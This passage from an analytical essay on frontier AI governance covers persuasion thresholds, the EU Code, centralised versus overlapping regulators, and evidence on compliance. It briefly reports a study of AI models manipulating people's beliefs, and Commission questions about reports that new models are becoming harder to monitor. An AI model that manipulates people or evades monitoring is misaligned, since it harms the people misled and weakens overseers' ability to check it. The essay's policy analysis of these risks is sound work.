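Measurability explains the difference somewhat better than new evidence does, since both companies could read the same published experiments. OpenAI had been testing persuasion for over a year, for instance by comparing a model's arguments with replies on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. This gave OpenAI a way to measure persuasiveness, but a high score does not show that a catastrophe is near. In its policy, Anthropic described persuasion as not yet understood well enough for a formal commitment.

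In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a model on about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics such as health and finance, and more frequent use of manipulative tactics was not reliably associated with greater success. A single threshold for manipulation may therefore be hard to defend even with good data.

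The disagreement probably stems mainly from different judgements about severity. OpenAI's criteria suit a pandemic or an attack on a power grid better than a gradual change in public opinion, which has no clear death toll and can be opposed by people trying to reverse it. Google DeepMind's definition also requires severe harm, but it includes harm that builds up over many conversations. Experiments alone can't establish either position, because each also depends on a judgement about how bad it is to mislead a million voters slightly.

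The law may have influenced Google DeepMind as well. The EU finished its Code in July 2025 and included harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. Google signed, and the new threshold appeared in September. OpenAI also signed, so it has committed to assessing manipulation in the models it offers in Europe, whatever its own framework tracks. The Code has therefore reduced, at least on paper, a difference that arose because each company chose which risks to track. Outsiders cannot easily compare how thorough the two companies are, because the Code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

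### One authority or several?

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of international trade, environmental and arms control bodies. A central body has more political weight, and smaller countries can take part more easily when they don't have to send experts to many forums. But central bodies can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut among 125 parties. Bad design or captured leadership in a central body also affects everything it governs, and treaties that many countries will sign often contain only weak obligations.

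Splitting governance among several bodies also carries risks, such as forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central regime for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They compared international institutions, so their reasoning applies only by analogy to the choice between one AI law and three. If it does apply, it favours combining issues that the same experts and measures can serve, which is more the case for model security than for biosecurity and election influence.

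Duplication can be useful as well as wasteful. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlapping agencies protect the public in the same way that a second set of brakes protects a driver. If two agencies each miss 20% of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, they both miss only

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$$

or 4%. Michael Ting (2003) showed with a formal model that an agency may work less hard when it can rely on another. If each agency relaxed and missed 40%, both would miss 16%. That is still better than one careful agency, but at twice the number of staff, and only if their mistakes remain independent.

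The EU's and California's checks are probably not independent, because a developer can send both much the same framework, based on the same tests. A flaw in those tests would mislead both regulators. The overlap between these laws therefore adds little expense for the company but also little protection. Protection would be greater if each regulator commissioned its own tests.

The same problem limits experimentation. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and New York will give them 72 hours. Comparing the two rules could be instructive, but the same few companies are subject to both and may follow the stricter one everywhere. Countries can learn more from trying different rules on businesses with local operations, such as telephone companies and some DNA suppliers.

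Authority can be divided even under a single law. The AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement of the AI Act, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be the contact point for market surveillance. This delay affects the rules for organisations that use AI much more than the AI Office's direct power over general-purpose models. Xinhua also reports that a single amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028. Opponents can concentrate their efforts on one law when it contains all the rules, though in this case the duties on general-purpose models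 took effect on time.

### Shared duties with separate tests and checkpoints

Arguments for uniform rules mostly concern what developers do, while those for different rules mostly concern how harm happens afterwards. A mixed design tries to address both concerns. It would require all large developers to secure their models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and admit outside evaluators. Specialists in each domain would choose the tests and thresholds, and separate laws would cover checkpoints that developers don't control, such as DNA orders.

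Suppose a developer has a new model that is much better at programming than the last one but no better at biology. The developer would secure the weights and give evaluators access once for all three domains. Cyber specialists would run new simulated attacks and might require identity checks for some customers. Biologists could rely on their earlier results after a quick check. Persuasion auditors might look at how the model behaves over long conversations, without a pass mark. DNA suppliers would keep screening every order, including those from people who used a downloaded model that no regulator had seen.

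The EU Code already works like the developer's half of this design, but it cannot bind a DNA supplier. The two halves also need to exchange information. If evaluators found that a model could redesign toxins to get past screening software, the people who maintain that software would need to know quickly. European companies' reports go to the AI Office, and CalMatters explains that under SB 53, summaries of catastrophic risk assessments go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Neither body runs DNA screening, so a warning could reach an official with no power to act on it.

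Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a related combination for government bodies, in which one adaptive process treats misuse, malfunctions and society-wide effects differently. Xavier acknowledges that the proposal has not been tested. It also divides risks by how they arise, so deliberate biological attacks, hacking and covert persuasion would all count mainly as misuse. One can therefore accept Xavier's argument without supporting different instruments for those three.

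A mixed design would be more expensive than a uniform one, and it could have the faults of both uniform and domain-specific designs. If the shared trigger remained 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, the rules would still not cover Evo 2, however much biological expertise the specialists had. Specialists might also make inconsistent decisions, with one group asking a developer to remove hacking knowledge that another group wants defenders to have. Someone would need the authority to settle such conflicts, which is part of the argument for a central body.

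### Evidence on compliance and outcomes

Regulators have begun requesting information from AI companies, but the results are mostly private. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. There seems to be no public record of a fine under these rules so far.

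The AI Office may struggle to check the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts its evaluation unit at 36 people, which would be nine for each of the Code's four named risks if they divided their time equally. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The AI Office has at least started to look beyond tests done before release. At a July meeting with companies that signed the Code, it discussed using information about how people use the models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

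California depends even more on outsiders noticing a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that enforcement will rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state's first anonymised summary of incident reports, due in January 2027, will show how many incidents companies reported, but a low number could mean that models are safe, that reporting thresholds are high or that companies failed to report incidents.

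Voluntary promises have a mixed record. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta released its most advanced downloadable models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own framework, and that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept safety commitments made to the White House. The average was 53% overall but only 17% for securing model weights. Outsiders could find the least evidence for this duty, which has the clearest case for a uniform rule. A low score can reflect secrecy as well as inaction, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail.
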